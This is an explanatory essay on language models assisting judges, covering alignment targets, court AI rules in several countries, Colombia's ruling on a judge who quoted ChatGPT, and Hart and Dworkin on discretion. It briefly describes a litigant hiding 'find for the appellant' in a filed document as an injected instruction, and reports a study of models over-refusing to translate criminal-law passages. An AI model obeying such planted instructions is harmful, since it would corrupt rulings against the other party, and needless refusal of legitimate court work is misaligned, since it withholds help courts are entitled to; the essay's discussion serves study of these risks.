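# Language models that assist judges, and whose values they should serve

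## Judging, language models and the idea of an alignment target

Courts in several countries use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise case files, research law, draft reasons and sometimes suggest sentences. The people who build and configure such a model have to decide whether its output should serve the law as enacted, the judge who typed the request, the people whose case is before the court, or justice in some wider sense. In a routine case, all of these may lead to the same draft, which makes the choice easy to overlook. Understanding when they would lead to different drafts requires a rough picture of what judges do and how a model comes to behave as it does.

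### What a judge does

When a shopper slips on a wet floor and sues the shop, the judge has to find the facts, such as whether the floor was wet, for how long, and whether anyone put out a sign. (In some countries a jury does this in certain cases.) She identifies the governing law, here negligence, and applies it to the facts. If the shop is liable, she chooses a remedy, usually a sum of money; in a criminal case the corresponding step is sentencing. Then she gives reasons for her decision. In practice judges move back and forth between these steps, because which facts matter depends on which law applies.

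The judge is not free to do as she likes at any of them. Rules of evidence limit what she may consider and settle who has to prove what. To work out the law in a common-law system such as the American one, she usually begins with statutes and constitutions, then turns to precedents, the earlier decisions in similar cases, and looks for the pattern behind them (Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). A precedent from a higher court binds her even if she thinks it wrong, and courts also tend to follow their own past decisions. In civil-law countries such as France, a single decision formally carries less weight, and Caputo mentions a doctrine under which something like binding precedent emerges only after a long series of similar rulings. Statutes often set a maximum or minimum sentence. Where statutes and precedents allow more than one answer, the judge chooses on grounds such as justice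 or policy. Lawyers call this freedom discretion, and legal philosophers dispute how much of it there is.

Appeal is the last stage, and it can review all the earlier ones. A higher court can usually correct a mistake of law outright. It is more reluctant to overturn findings of fact by a judge who heard the witnesses, although in a number of civil-law countries the first appeal reopens the facts. It also tends to allow some leeway on the size of an award or the length of a sentence. The appeal court works largely from the written reasons, and a litigant who does not know why she lost will struggle to show that the judge made a mistake. Later judges read the same reasons when they decide whether the case is a precedent for their own.

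### Rules and standards

The shop's duty to take "reasonable care" is a standard, which leaves the judge to settle the outcome in the individual case. A rule, such as "within 14 days" rather than "within a reasonable time", fixes the outcome in advance. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) locates the difference in timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anybody acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to behave and for the court that later judges them. The amount of detail in a law is a separate question, since a tax schedule of many pages and a speed limit of one number are both rules.

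Rules are known to fit their purposes imperfectly. If a 14-day limit on appeals exists to prevent needless delay, it is overinclusive when it bars someone who had a good excuse for being late, and underinclusive when it admits someone who delayed for 13 days without one. A standard can avoid both errors, but people can't know exactly how it applies to them until a court has ruled.

Applying a rule also requires interpretation. Caputo borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's case of a ban on vehicles in a park, where only examples can show what "vehicles" covers. Even with a time limit, which seems more precise, someone has to decide whether the 14 days start when the tribunal signs its order or when the letter reaches the tenant.

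### How a language model comes to behave as it does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model. For text, the model predicts what comes next, and whenever it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. In Caputo's example, the likely continuation of "Once upon a" is "time". Developers usually add some randomness when the model runs, so the same request can produce two different drafts.

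The resulting base model has been trained on a great deal of legal writing and has learned from it which text tends to follow which. It may therefore produce a likely sentence about eviction law that is out of date or comes from another country.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into something that answers requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people assess the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. For mathematics or computer code, developers can reward correct answers directly, because a program can check them. This works only partly for legal drafting, because a program can check a quotation against the statute book but cannot settle whether a delay was reasonable.

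Somebody therefore has to decide what the feedback should favour. According to Caputo, the companies that develop the models write the policies for this themselves. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a second model gives the feedback, based on principles that people have written. Either way, the developer has influenced what the model will draft before anyone at the court uses it.

Developers train models to refuse help with crime, which can be awkward in criminal courts, where descriptions of crime are routine. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes a test for this problem in which models were asked to translate or summarise Swiss legal passages. Three other language models labelled each answer for refusals and disclaimers, and the majority decided.

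A model can also write fluent judicial reasons, but in a 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner doubted that such reasons are what led the model to its answer. He pointed to a similar gap between how human judges reach decisions and how they justify them in public. But human judges work within a hierarchy of courts that can question them, and Posner thought that setting would be hard to reproduce for a machine.

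### Principals and alignment targets

Several parties have a stake in a model that a court uses. The developer trains it. The court administration buys and configures it, perhaps through a software firm, and can write instructions that apply to every request. The judge asks for drafts and signs the resulting decisions, but the person typing the requests is often a clerk (an official or junior lawyer who works for the judge). The litigants, such as a landlord and tenant or the prosecution and defendant, may never use the model, although the decision is about them.

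Developers use the term "principal" for anyone whose instructions they have built a model to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests count but who give no instructions. For example, if Claude translates for one person in a conversation, that person is a principal and the other speaker is not, though Claude should still be honest and considerate towards both.

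In court, the developer, the administration and the judge are principals, and so is the clerk when acting for the judge. A litigant ordinarily is not a principal. Her appeal form reaches the model as a document in the file, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat any instructions inside a document as information, not commands. This protects the court against a party who hides "find for the appellant" in a document, but it also means that the litigant, who has the most to lose, has no say in how the model behaves.

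An alignment target is the person, text or standard whose requirements a model's output should satisfy. The term is broader than "principal" because a statute can be a target even if no legislator ever instructs the model. Researchers use the term in different ways. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) use it only for the behaviour that developers want from a system, and call what developers align the system to the "normative concept". When they and their annotators labelled 281 research papers by target, the most frequent label was "underspecified".

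Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, divide alignment into a normative problem, how AI systems should act, and a technical one, how to make sure they do. A court could settle the normative problem by choosing an alignment target and still find that the model it bought behaves differently.

The obvious candidate for an alignment target is the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of intended model behaviour, describes the company's assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", within limits meant to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that if models were trained to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would end up ruling on moral questions for everybody.

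That is a serious argument, especially for courts, since few people would want a software company to decide eviction appeals. But it is strongest when users are deciding about their own affairs. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". A judge who asks for a draft eviction ruling is not deciding about her own life. The ruling is within her purview because making it is her job, but she holds that power on conditions set by statutes and precedents and enforced by the court above her, and the tenant never agreed to live by her personal wishes.

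*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) states that there must be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates a system, from social alignment, with the goals of society at large. Social alignment takes account of externalities, the effects that an action has on others. An externality is usually a by-product, like smoke from a factory, but a judgment exists to bind the people it names. An alignment target that leaves those people out therefore omits most of what the judge is doing.

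*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system serving someone in a particular role should meet the norms proper to that role, and that the person's preferences are at most evidence of what those norms are. This suits a court better than "do what the user wants". It also shifts the disagreement to the norms themselves, because lawyers do not agree on what the role of a judge demands when a clear statute produces a harsh result.

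A judge's wishes can conflict. Askell and colleagues distinguish immediate desires from final goals, and a judge who would like to allow an appeal presumably also wants her judgment to survive any further appeal. To serve her well, a model might have to warn her that the statute does not support the outcome she prefers. A model aligned with the judge will therefore often give the same advice as one aligned with the law. The choice between these targets is tested when the judge knows what the law requires and would still prefer something else.

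### An invented case: the late appeal

The following case and statute are invented. A tenant wants to appeal against her eviction order. Under the statute, she must file within 14 days, and a late appeal "shall be dismissed". She was in hospital and filed on day 15. The judge asks a language model to draft the decision.

If the model served the statute, its draft would dismiss the appeal for being a day late and treat the tenant's hospital stay as irrelevant. If it served the judge's inclination, the draft would argue as strongly as possible for whichever outcome the judge had hinted at. If it served both parties' right to be heard, the draft would set out fully what the tenant and landlord each had to say about the delay, and flag any point that one of them had not yet had a chance to answer. If it served fairness, the draft would let the appeal go ahead, on the ground that nobody should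 lose their home for missing a deadline while in hospital.

The last of these drafts is clearly hard to reconcile with the words "shall be dismissed". A less obvious problem is that the landlord may have relied on the deadline and can also appeal to fairness. The draft built around the parties' right to be heard may leave the judge without a proposed outcome.

In a variant of the case, another section of the same statute lets the court extend time "in the interests of justice". The 14-day limit is still a rule, but the power to extend it is a standard. A draft that serves the statute must now address whether a stay in hospital justifies one extra day, as well as whether the deadline was missed. It may well reach the result that seemed fair in the original case, which the legislature now permits. The judge also has more lawful room to follow her own inclination, though an appeal court could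 still ask what her view of justice was based on.

The section's wording does not settle what those interests are, so anything the model drafts will rely on some view of them. That view may come from earlier decisions on extensions of time, from the judge's own instructions, or from ratings that a developer collected long before the tenant fell ill.

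## What courts use language models for and what they forbid

How much a model's view of justice matters depends on its task. A model that transcribes a hearing rarely has to weigh a tenant's hospital stay against a deadline, but a model that drafts the judge's reasons can hardly avoid it. Courts use models for both tasks and for many in between, and most of their rules try to set which of these tasks a judge may give to a model.

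### Recording, anonymising and proofreading

All judges in England and Wales can use a secure version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and a second secure system that grew out of in-house work by the courts service and the Ministry of Justice. Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, described some of the uses in a speech covered in New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). After a judge writes a judgment in the normal way, the AI suggests what to remove so that readers cannot identify the people involved, a particular concern in family cases. The judge decides which suggestions to use. Some judges found that it flagged not only names but also combinations of details that might together identify someone. Birss uses AI to look for internal inconsistencies in his own judgments. He doesn't always agree with its suggestions, but they have led him to clarify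 some wording.

The Justice AI Unit, a British government team, is piloting live transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, so that judges can listen instead of taking notes. The unit reports that judges there have less administrative work and prepare decisions faster. In Canada, the Federal Court uses AI to help the specialists who translate its decisions, and has a quality control system to check that the translation matches the original reasons and outcome.

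Suggested edits are fairly easy to supervise, because the judge can compare each one with her own words. The English transcription tool is harder to supervise, because it also turns what people said into structured case notes, and notes leave things out. If a tenant mentions her hospital stay once and the notes omit it, the judge may have no reason to go back to the recording.

### Summaries and legal research

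In June 2026 British ministers announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales and has a long backlog. According to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), nobody had yet developed the technology. The Ministry of Justice said it would test it in "highly controlled environments" and named case management, listing (scheduling cases) and administration as its tasks. Scottish Legal News' *England* describes "digital paralegals" that would also summarise documents and research precedents. Researching precedents goes well beyond scheduling, because finding the relevant ones is part of working out what the law is.

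Canadian courts have been wary of this step. For *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, Mach (2026) surveyed 51 courts and received replies from 21. Only three of those had rules on what law clerks may do with generative AI, although clerks are often the ones who would use it. At the British Columbia Court of Appeal, clerks may read the AI-generated case summaries on CanLII, a public legal database, to get an overview of a case, but they may not cite them. They may also use a search tool that converts a plain question into search terms and returns a list of cases, which they must then read. The Quebec Court of Appeal reported in the spring of 2026 that several of its judges had tested AI legal software for several weeks. The test raised so many concerns that the court barred judges, clerks and other staff from using it.

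The Superior Court of Québec ran the best-documented Canadian trial, from December 2025 to March 2026, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Forty-two judges volunteered and the court selected 22. They had nine AI agents, each limited to one task, such as answering questions about the Civil Code. The court switched off web browsing and, Mach reports, blocked the model's general knowledge, so that answers would come from the statutes and guides the court had loaded. The judges used the writing assistant most, with 479 sessions. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% had used the agents to revise text and 53% for legal research.

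Most of these judges liked the agents, and 84% thought that AI was compatible with the judicial function, given clear governance. But they had volunteered, and the court dropped a planned control group because it lacked the capacity to run one. The survey shows that judges felt independent, but it can't show whether the agents changed their judgments. The court also documented fewer than ten hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 893 sessions, though others may have gone unnoticed.

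In the United States, *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a cautious and fragmented judiciary with many local experiments and few AI systems built specifically for courts. Surveys may miss some of judges' AI use. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) pointed out that some judges may be using generative AI without realising it, because software companies now build it into ordinary products.

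### Drafting decisions

Brazilian courts go much further, and their caseload helps to explain why. Ferrari and colleagues put it at about 83.8 million active cases in 2023. The average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, or roughly 8.6 final rulings every working day. Many judges started using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their own, often through personal subscriptions, to summarise files or compare witness statements. Courts then built systems themselves:

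- ASSIS, at the Rio de Janeiro State Court, produces draft decisions and summaries from the case file and existing case law.
- Logos, at the Superior Court of Justice, helps prepare draft rulings. The court wants them to be faster and more uniform.
- ChatJT, in the labour courts, draws on labour decisions from the lowest court to the highest and is meant to help judges follow prevailing precedent.
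- MARIA, at the Supreme Court, drafts summaries and headnotes (short statements of what a decision held), which the justices edit and approve.

Brazil also has older systems that sort cases without drafting anything. The Supreme Court's VICTOR flags appeals that may raise one of 28 recognised constitutional themes, and a civil servant makes the final decision. Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, groups appeals that raise similar legal questions, so a single precedent can settle them.

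In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in China built a system that now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation, from case filing and review to hearings and document preparation. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the court's figures, which show that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the Guangdong province average. Dozens of other Chinese cities are due to get the system. The court's research partner, the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), says in its *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* that the system has assisted in over 600,000 cases.

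A rise of 50% in one year is large enough that the system probably contributed to it. But the figure comes from the court that built the system, and changes in filings or staffing between the two years would also affect it. Data on successful appeals would be more informative about whether the decisions were right, since this figure measures only speed.

Courts in China and Brazil rely on judges to check what the model has written, but caseloads limit the time judges have to do this. A Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year finishes about three per working day, and the average Brazilian judge finishes nearly three times as many.

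### The judge must decide

There is hardly any disagreement that AI may assist judges but not replace them. Zhang Jun, the president of China's Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports. The court had adopted the same principle in December 2022. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI reserve judicial authority for the courts, guarantee access to a human judge and state that a model's output is never binding. The judiciary of England and Wales published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in October, which lets AI support the work of the courts but not replace judicial decision-making, according to Scottish Legal News.

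How much the agreement restricts courts depends on what counts as deciding. The Shenzhen court and its partners have drawn up a "negative list" for AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. According to SRIBD, the list prohibits courts from delegating powers of adjudication or approval to an agent, giving it data that has not been cleaned, anonymised and reviewed, letting it use uncertified components, or bypassing safety controls such as audit trails. The list does not prohibit an agent from drafting a judgment for a judge to approve.

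Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises all the country's courts except the Supreme Court, adopted binding rules on AI, Resolution 615, in March 2025. Ferrari and colleagues have direct knowledge of the rules because Ferrari, a federal judge, served on the group that drafted them. The resolution sorts AI systems by risk and requires courts to register them on a national platform. Judges may use AI to help with drafting, but a human must review the text before it enters a decision, and a judge may not rely on the output alone. Judges also may not ask a generative model what they should decide.

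That last rule is harder to follow than it looks. If a judge gives a model the file on the late appeal and asks for a draft decision, the draft has to either dismiss the appeal or let it go ahead, so she has in effect asked the model what to decide. She can avoid this by deciding first and then asking for, say, a draft that dismisses the appeal. A court could require judges to decide first, and a system could enforce this by asking for the outcome before it produces any text.

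The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if courts are meant to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Systems for purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, fall outside this class. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage risks, keep technical documentation, enable human oversight and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until supporting standards were ready, and to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

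The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI to federal courts in July 2025, the same month that two federal judges withdrew orders containing fabricated material. The guidance allows courts to use and experiment with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It requires users to verify whatever the AI generates and leaves individual courts to set their own policies. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) introduces a more detailed, unofficial guide that four judges and a law professor have since written. They based it on duties judges already had under the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct.

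### The Cartagena judge who consulted ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court had to apply the principle to a judge who had openly put a chatbot's answers into his judgment. The case began in 2022, when a single mother in Cartagena asked her autistic son's health insurer to exempt him from fees for his care and to pay for his transport to therapy. She had no steady job and could not afford the costs. When the insurer did not process the exemption, she filed a *tutela*, a fast claim for the protection of fundamental rights. The insurer argued that autism was not, strictly speaking, the kind of intellectual disability that qualified for an exemption. In December a municipal judge ruled largely in her favour, and the insurer appealed.

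On 30 January 2023 a labour judge confirmed the ruling. He reasoned that the fees were a barrier to health care because the insurer had not shown that the family could pay. He then cited a law on technology in court proceedings, said he would use AI to "extend the arguments" for his decision, and copied four questions and ChatGPT's replies into the judgment. He asked whether a minor with autism is exempt from the fees, whether judges should grant a *tutela* in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. All four replies tended to support the mother's case, although one included the caveat that every case is unique.

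Two Constitutional Court justices and the national ombudsman's office pressed for a review. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024), the Court considered whether a judge or a machine had made the decision, and whether the decision was properly reasoned or relied on a model's inventions and biases. A decision made by a machine, or one without proper reasons, could have breached the right to due process.

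The Court held that there had been no breach, because the judge had turned to ChatGPT only after reaching a reasoned decision. It relied on the order of the judgment, in which he stated his thesis, identified the constitutional provisions and a precedent with matching facts, resolved the case, and only then introduced the questions to ChatGPT. The judge also testified that he had made the decision himself. The Court therefore accepted the use of ChatGPT as valid. On the merits, it extended the transport order, which the lower courts had limited to therapy sessions, to all the travel that the boy's treatment required.

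This is a lenient test of who decided. Judges can write the parts of a judgment in any order, so one who had asked ChatGPT first could have produced the same document. The earlier ruling and the precedent independently supported the decision here, but in a case without them, the Court would have had little to rely on besides the judge's word.

To check the quality of the answers, the Court had three members of its staff put the judge's questions to the same version of ChatGPT in March 2024, each from a separate account. One used his exact wording but accidentally skipped a question, another first wrote that they were a Colombian labour judge, and the third wrote that they were a Colombian law student. In 2023, ChatGPT had begun its answer on whether the boy was exempt with a plain yes. Asked the same question in 2024, it replied that exemptions vary by country. The staff member who claimed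 to be a labour judge got an answer about Colombian law, with advice to consult a specialist lawyer or the health authorities. The Court concluded that answers change over time and with the context the user supplies.

ChatGPT's original yes also had a problem. It attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, but the Court, in the summary of its decision, based it on two other laws, from 2011 and 2013, and a 2022 decree. The boy was entitled to the exemption either way, so a reader who checked only the outcome would have found nothing wrong.

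The Court's staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. It said it could not, which the Court took as a sign that the tool knows its limitations. That argument seems weak, because the reply came from the same process that had produced the confident answers of 2023, and a differently trained model might reply differently without being any better or worse at law.

The judge had protected the family's privacy by keeping personal data out of his questions, but in the Court's view he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. The Court warned that a judge who includes AI-generated text without any control fails in the duty to give reasons. If the reasoning includes false output, it may be invalid and the decision may violate due process. The Court also argued that the tool, like the judge, should be impartial, since a hidden bias could harm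 one of the parties. It set out twelve principles for court staff, including human control, verification and equality, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to publish a guide.

### Quebec's guidelines

Two incidents preceded Quebec's rules. In March 2026 *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, which raised the suspicion that AI had been used. This gave the courts a sense of urgency, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The Superior Court also set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because the arbitrator had used AI to help write the reasons. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, lists among the court's concerns that AI makes up references and that its programmed logic is too rigid for exercising discretion. Rigidity is an odd complaint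 about language models, given how much ChatGPT's answers shifted in the Colombian test.

The chief judges of Quebec's courts signed common guidelines on 31 August 2026, published as the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines say judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or writing any part of the analysis. A judge may consider using it to correct, rephrase or translate texts she has already written, except draft judgments. She could have a model polish a speech, for example, but not her reasons for a decision. The guidelines are recommendations, although one passage states that AI "must not" be used for purposes such as formulating those reasons.

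By this standard, Birss should not be using AI to look for inconsistencies in his judgments. The difference is partly practical. English judges have secure systems, while Quebec judges have no approved one, so their guidelines advise them not to give an AI tool draft judgments or notes on a pending case. The guidelines also provide for a review if secure systems become available, so Quebec may one day allow its judges to have AI proofread their drafts. The ban on AI-written analysis seems more permanent, because the chief judges base it on the view that judging is an exclusively human act.

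The guidelines allow summaries if they are "strictly descriptive". A model may help report what somebody said or wrote, and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is sensible, but any summary has to leave something out. A model summarising the tenant's testimony in one page must omit some of what she said, and it is hard to see how it could choose what to omit without some standard for what matters. The guidelines deal with this by requiring the judge to check everything against the source. That works, but it uses up much of the time saved, and the guidelines acknowledge that checking may cancel out the gain.

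In their guidelines, the chief judges also considered how a model can influence a judge who means to stay independent. In an optional checklist, they ask whether she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. That record would have been useful in the Cartagena case. They also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the model, like "find for the appellant" in the hypothetical example in section 1.

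In both Quebec and Shenzhen, only judges are supposed to decide cases. Quebec treats writing the reasons as part of deciding, while Shenzhen lets a system help prepare the documents as long as the judge keeps the power to approve them. The argument for Quebec's approach is that writing tests a judge's reasoning. A judge who tries to explain why a day's delay is fatal to a case may find that she cannot do it convincingly and change her mind. She loses that chance if a fluent explanation is already on her screen. The argument for Shenzhen's approach is that slow courts also do harm. A landlord waiting a year for a ruling may care little about who wrote the first draft, and many repetitive cases may involve no hard reasoning to lose. This argument is stronger the more routine the case, but someone first has to recognise which cases are routine, and a judge who sees only a summary is badly placed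 to do that.

### What the rules leave open

Suppose the judge in the late appeal reads the model's draft carefully, confirms that the cited law exists, agrees with the result and signs. She has met Brazil's requirement of human review and, apparently, the Chinese principle that AI only assists. But the model may have based its draft on the statute, her own inclination or a general idea of fairness, and rules about who decides don't settle which of these it should have used.

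The Colombian test may inadvertently encourage models to act as advocates for the judge's conclusion. A judge who must decide before consulting the model will tend to ask, as the Cartagena judge did, for more arguments supporting the decision. The model would have helped him and the insurer more by pointing out that the exemption came from different laws, or by looking for the strongest objection to his ruling.

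ChatJT is supposed to bring rulings into line with prevailing precedent. This is an alignment target, but an incomplete one, because some cases have no precedent. In the Quebec pilot, evaluators checked whether the agents for the legal codes quoted the expected article word for word. Both Quebec's guidelines and the Colombian ruling require judges to use accurate sources. These requirements can catch an invented case or the wrong statute. They help less when the court may extend time "in the interests of justice", because a draft that grants the extension and a draft that refuses it can both quote that section accurately.

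The EU's accuracy requirement raises the same difficulty. To measure how accurately a system applies "the interests of justice", its supplier would first have to decide which answers are correct.

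## Judicial discretion

A supplier who measures a legal model's accuracy assumes that correct answers exist. Legal philosophers disagree about whether they exist in hard cases, where competent lawyers disagree about what the law requires. If the law always contains an answer, "serve the law" is a complete instruction for a court to give a model. If the law sometimes contains none, a model with that instruction will still produce a draft in those cases, but part of the draft will be based on something other than the law.

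### Core and penumbra

Much of the argument has been about the rule, mentioned in section 1, that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, pointed out that the rule plainly forbids a car, but that it is unclear whether it forbids roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. General words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not communicate with them. Hart called these the "core of settled meaning", and the debatable cases around them the penumbra. A roller skate has some features of a car and lacks others, and the facts don't determine which features count. The judge can't settle this by deduction, because she needs to know whether a skate is a vehicle before she can deduce anything from the rule. Hart wrote that someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case.

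In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used the term "open texture" for the way any general rule becomes uncertain at some point. Rules of interpretation do not remove this uncertainty, since they are also general rules whose words need interpreting. More fundamentally, better drafting would not remove it either, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not made up their minds about the ones they missed. Legislators who banned vehicles from a park, for example, had decided that peace there was worth keeping cars out. They had not decided whether it was worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question had not come up. A judge who rules on the toy car settles that question for the first time. The legislature could prevent this by rigidly defining "vehicle" in advance, but it would then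 be deciding future cases "in the dark".

Hart thought judges make law when they decide cases that a rule doesn't clearly cover. The judge asks whether the new case resembles the plain ones closely enough in relevant respects. Her answer need not be arbitrary, but it is "in effect a choice". Hart compared this role to that of an agency with delegated power to make rules. The power is small, since a judge deciding whether a toy car counts as a vehicle can't rewrite the traffic code. He also insisted that most law doesn't require such choices, and that people apply most rules to themselves without asking an official.

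The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller objected to Hart's account of the core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller largely accepted the penumbra but denied that language alone can fix a core, because a reader has to know a rule's purpose before she can tell what it covers. Hart later accepted that an agreed purpose can settle a case the words leave open. That shrinks the penumbra but doesn't resolve the truck case, where the words seem clear and the purpose casts doubt on them.

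If Hart is right, the law does not settle cases in the penumbra, so a drafting model cannot simply follow it there. A draft can still be bad because it invents a precedent or ignores the rule's purpose. But when two drafts are both well reasoned and consistent with the legal materials, neither is legally more correct. A model that returns only one has in effect chosen between them, based on its training or a hint in the judge's request. The judge can hardly take responsibility for a choice she doesn't know about, so on Hart's account the draft ought to show her which questions the law leaves open and what the options are.

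Some American judges already consult models about the meaning of words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". To test a claim about common knowledge in an animal-cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether a dog would be harmed by being left in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. Supporters hope that models will reflect how most people read a text better than a judge with a dictionary does. They may well be right about "landscaping". But a judge already knows that an ambulance is a vehicle, and confirming this with a model doesn't settle whether a ban on vehicles in a park should stop an ambulance on its way to a heart attack.

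Hart's distinction also bears on training. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on using formally verified law as a reward signal for legal AI, separates "bound" determinations, which correspond to Hart's core, from open-textured ones. A program could reward a model for working out that day 15 comes after day 14, but not for taking the right view of the toy car if there is no right view. Someone still has to sort the questions first, and a question may look bound, as in the case of Fuller's truck, until someone asks about the purpose of the rule.

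### Discretion by grant and discretion by accident

The hypothetical late appeal involves two kinds of uncertainty. The legislature tried to settle the deadline with a rule, but the rule does not make clear whether the 14 days run from the tribunal's signature or from the arrival of its letter. In the variant, the legislature deliberately left the court to decide whether to extend time "in the interests of justice".

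Hart distinguished two kinds of discretion in a 1956 lecture at Harvard. Scholars long thought the lecture was lost, but the *Harvard Law Review* published it as *Discretion* in 2013. Dajović reconstructs the distinction in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*. Lawmakers grant "express" or "avowed" discretion openly, for instance when they give an agency the power to issue licences or tell a court to apply a standard such as due care or the best interests of a child. A judge who picks a sentence between a minimum and a maximum also has express discretion. "Tacit" or "concealed" discretion arises when lawmakers have made a specific rule, but it yields no single answer in a case they did not foresee.

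Neither kind allows a judge to do as she pleases. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, places Hart's discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a clear rule. Someone who chooses a martini over a sherry because she likes martinis is not exercising discretion, and neither is someone who follows the rule of standing for the national anthem. Hart's main example was a young hostess who wonders whether to use the old silver knives at her first dinner party. They are beautiful, but heavy, rather blunt and a little pretentious. She wants a handsome table and comfortable guests, but no rule settles how to weigh one against the other, and she can't be sure how the evening will go. Her friends would more naturally call her decision wise or unwise than right or wrong.

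Hart thought that consistency with the rest of the legal system weighs heavily when a judge is trying to apply a rule, but may count for very little in avowed discretion. A model can therefore help with the starting date by looking up how the statute counts time elsewhere and how courts have read similar limits. Dajović argues that a judge who applies a standard like "the interests of justice" is weighing considerations against each other and not, strictly speaking, interpreting the standard's words. Here, those considerations include the reason for the delay, its length and its effect on the landlord. A model that treats this as a question of meaning could write a paragraph on the word "justice" and then do the weighing in half a sentence, where the judge may miss it.

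Even the most open-ended standard has clear cases. Hart observed that a price can be so high, or so low, that nobody would call it fair. Similarly, few judges would think that justice requires an extension for a tenant who appeals three years late and gives no reason.

### Dworkin's doughnut

Ronald Dworkin thought that lawyers were using the word "discretion" carelessly. In *The Model of Rules* (1967), he compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as a space left open by the restrictions around it. Saying that a judge has discretion therefore means little unless one knows which standards restrict her.

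He distinguished three senses of discretion, using the example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If the lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men, the sergeant has discretion in the weak sense that he must use judgment, because it may be hard to tell who they are. He has discretion in a second weak sense if nobody can overrule his choice. He has discretion in the strong sense only if the order was to take any five men he wanted, which gives him no standard for choosing. People can still call that choice stupid, but not disobedient.

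Everybody agrees that judges have discretion in the first sense, and that judges of the highest court have it in the second. Dworkin argued that Hart and other legal positivists wrongly inferred that judges have discretion in the third sense from the fact that they have it in the first. Positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, and not on whether it is morally good. In Dworkin's view, they saw that judges must use judgment when no rule settles a case, but they overlooked principles, and so concluded that no legal duty binds judges to decide such a case one way or the other. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, the statute on wills, read literally, let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The court refused to let him, on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Such a principle doesn't dictate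 a result as a 14-day limit does, since other principles may outweigh it. But if it binds the judge, her task is like that of the sergeant who must find the most experienced men, in that it is difficult and she can get it wrong.

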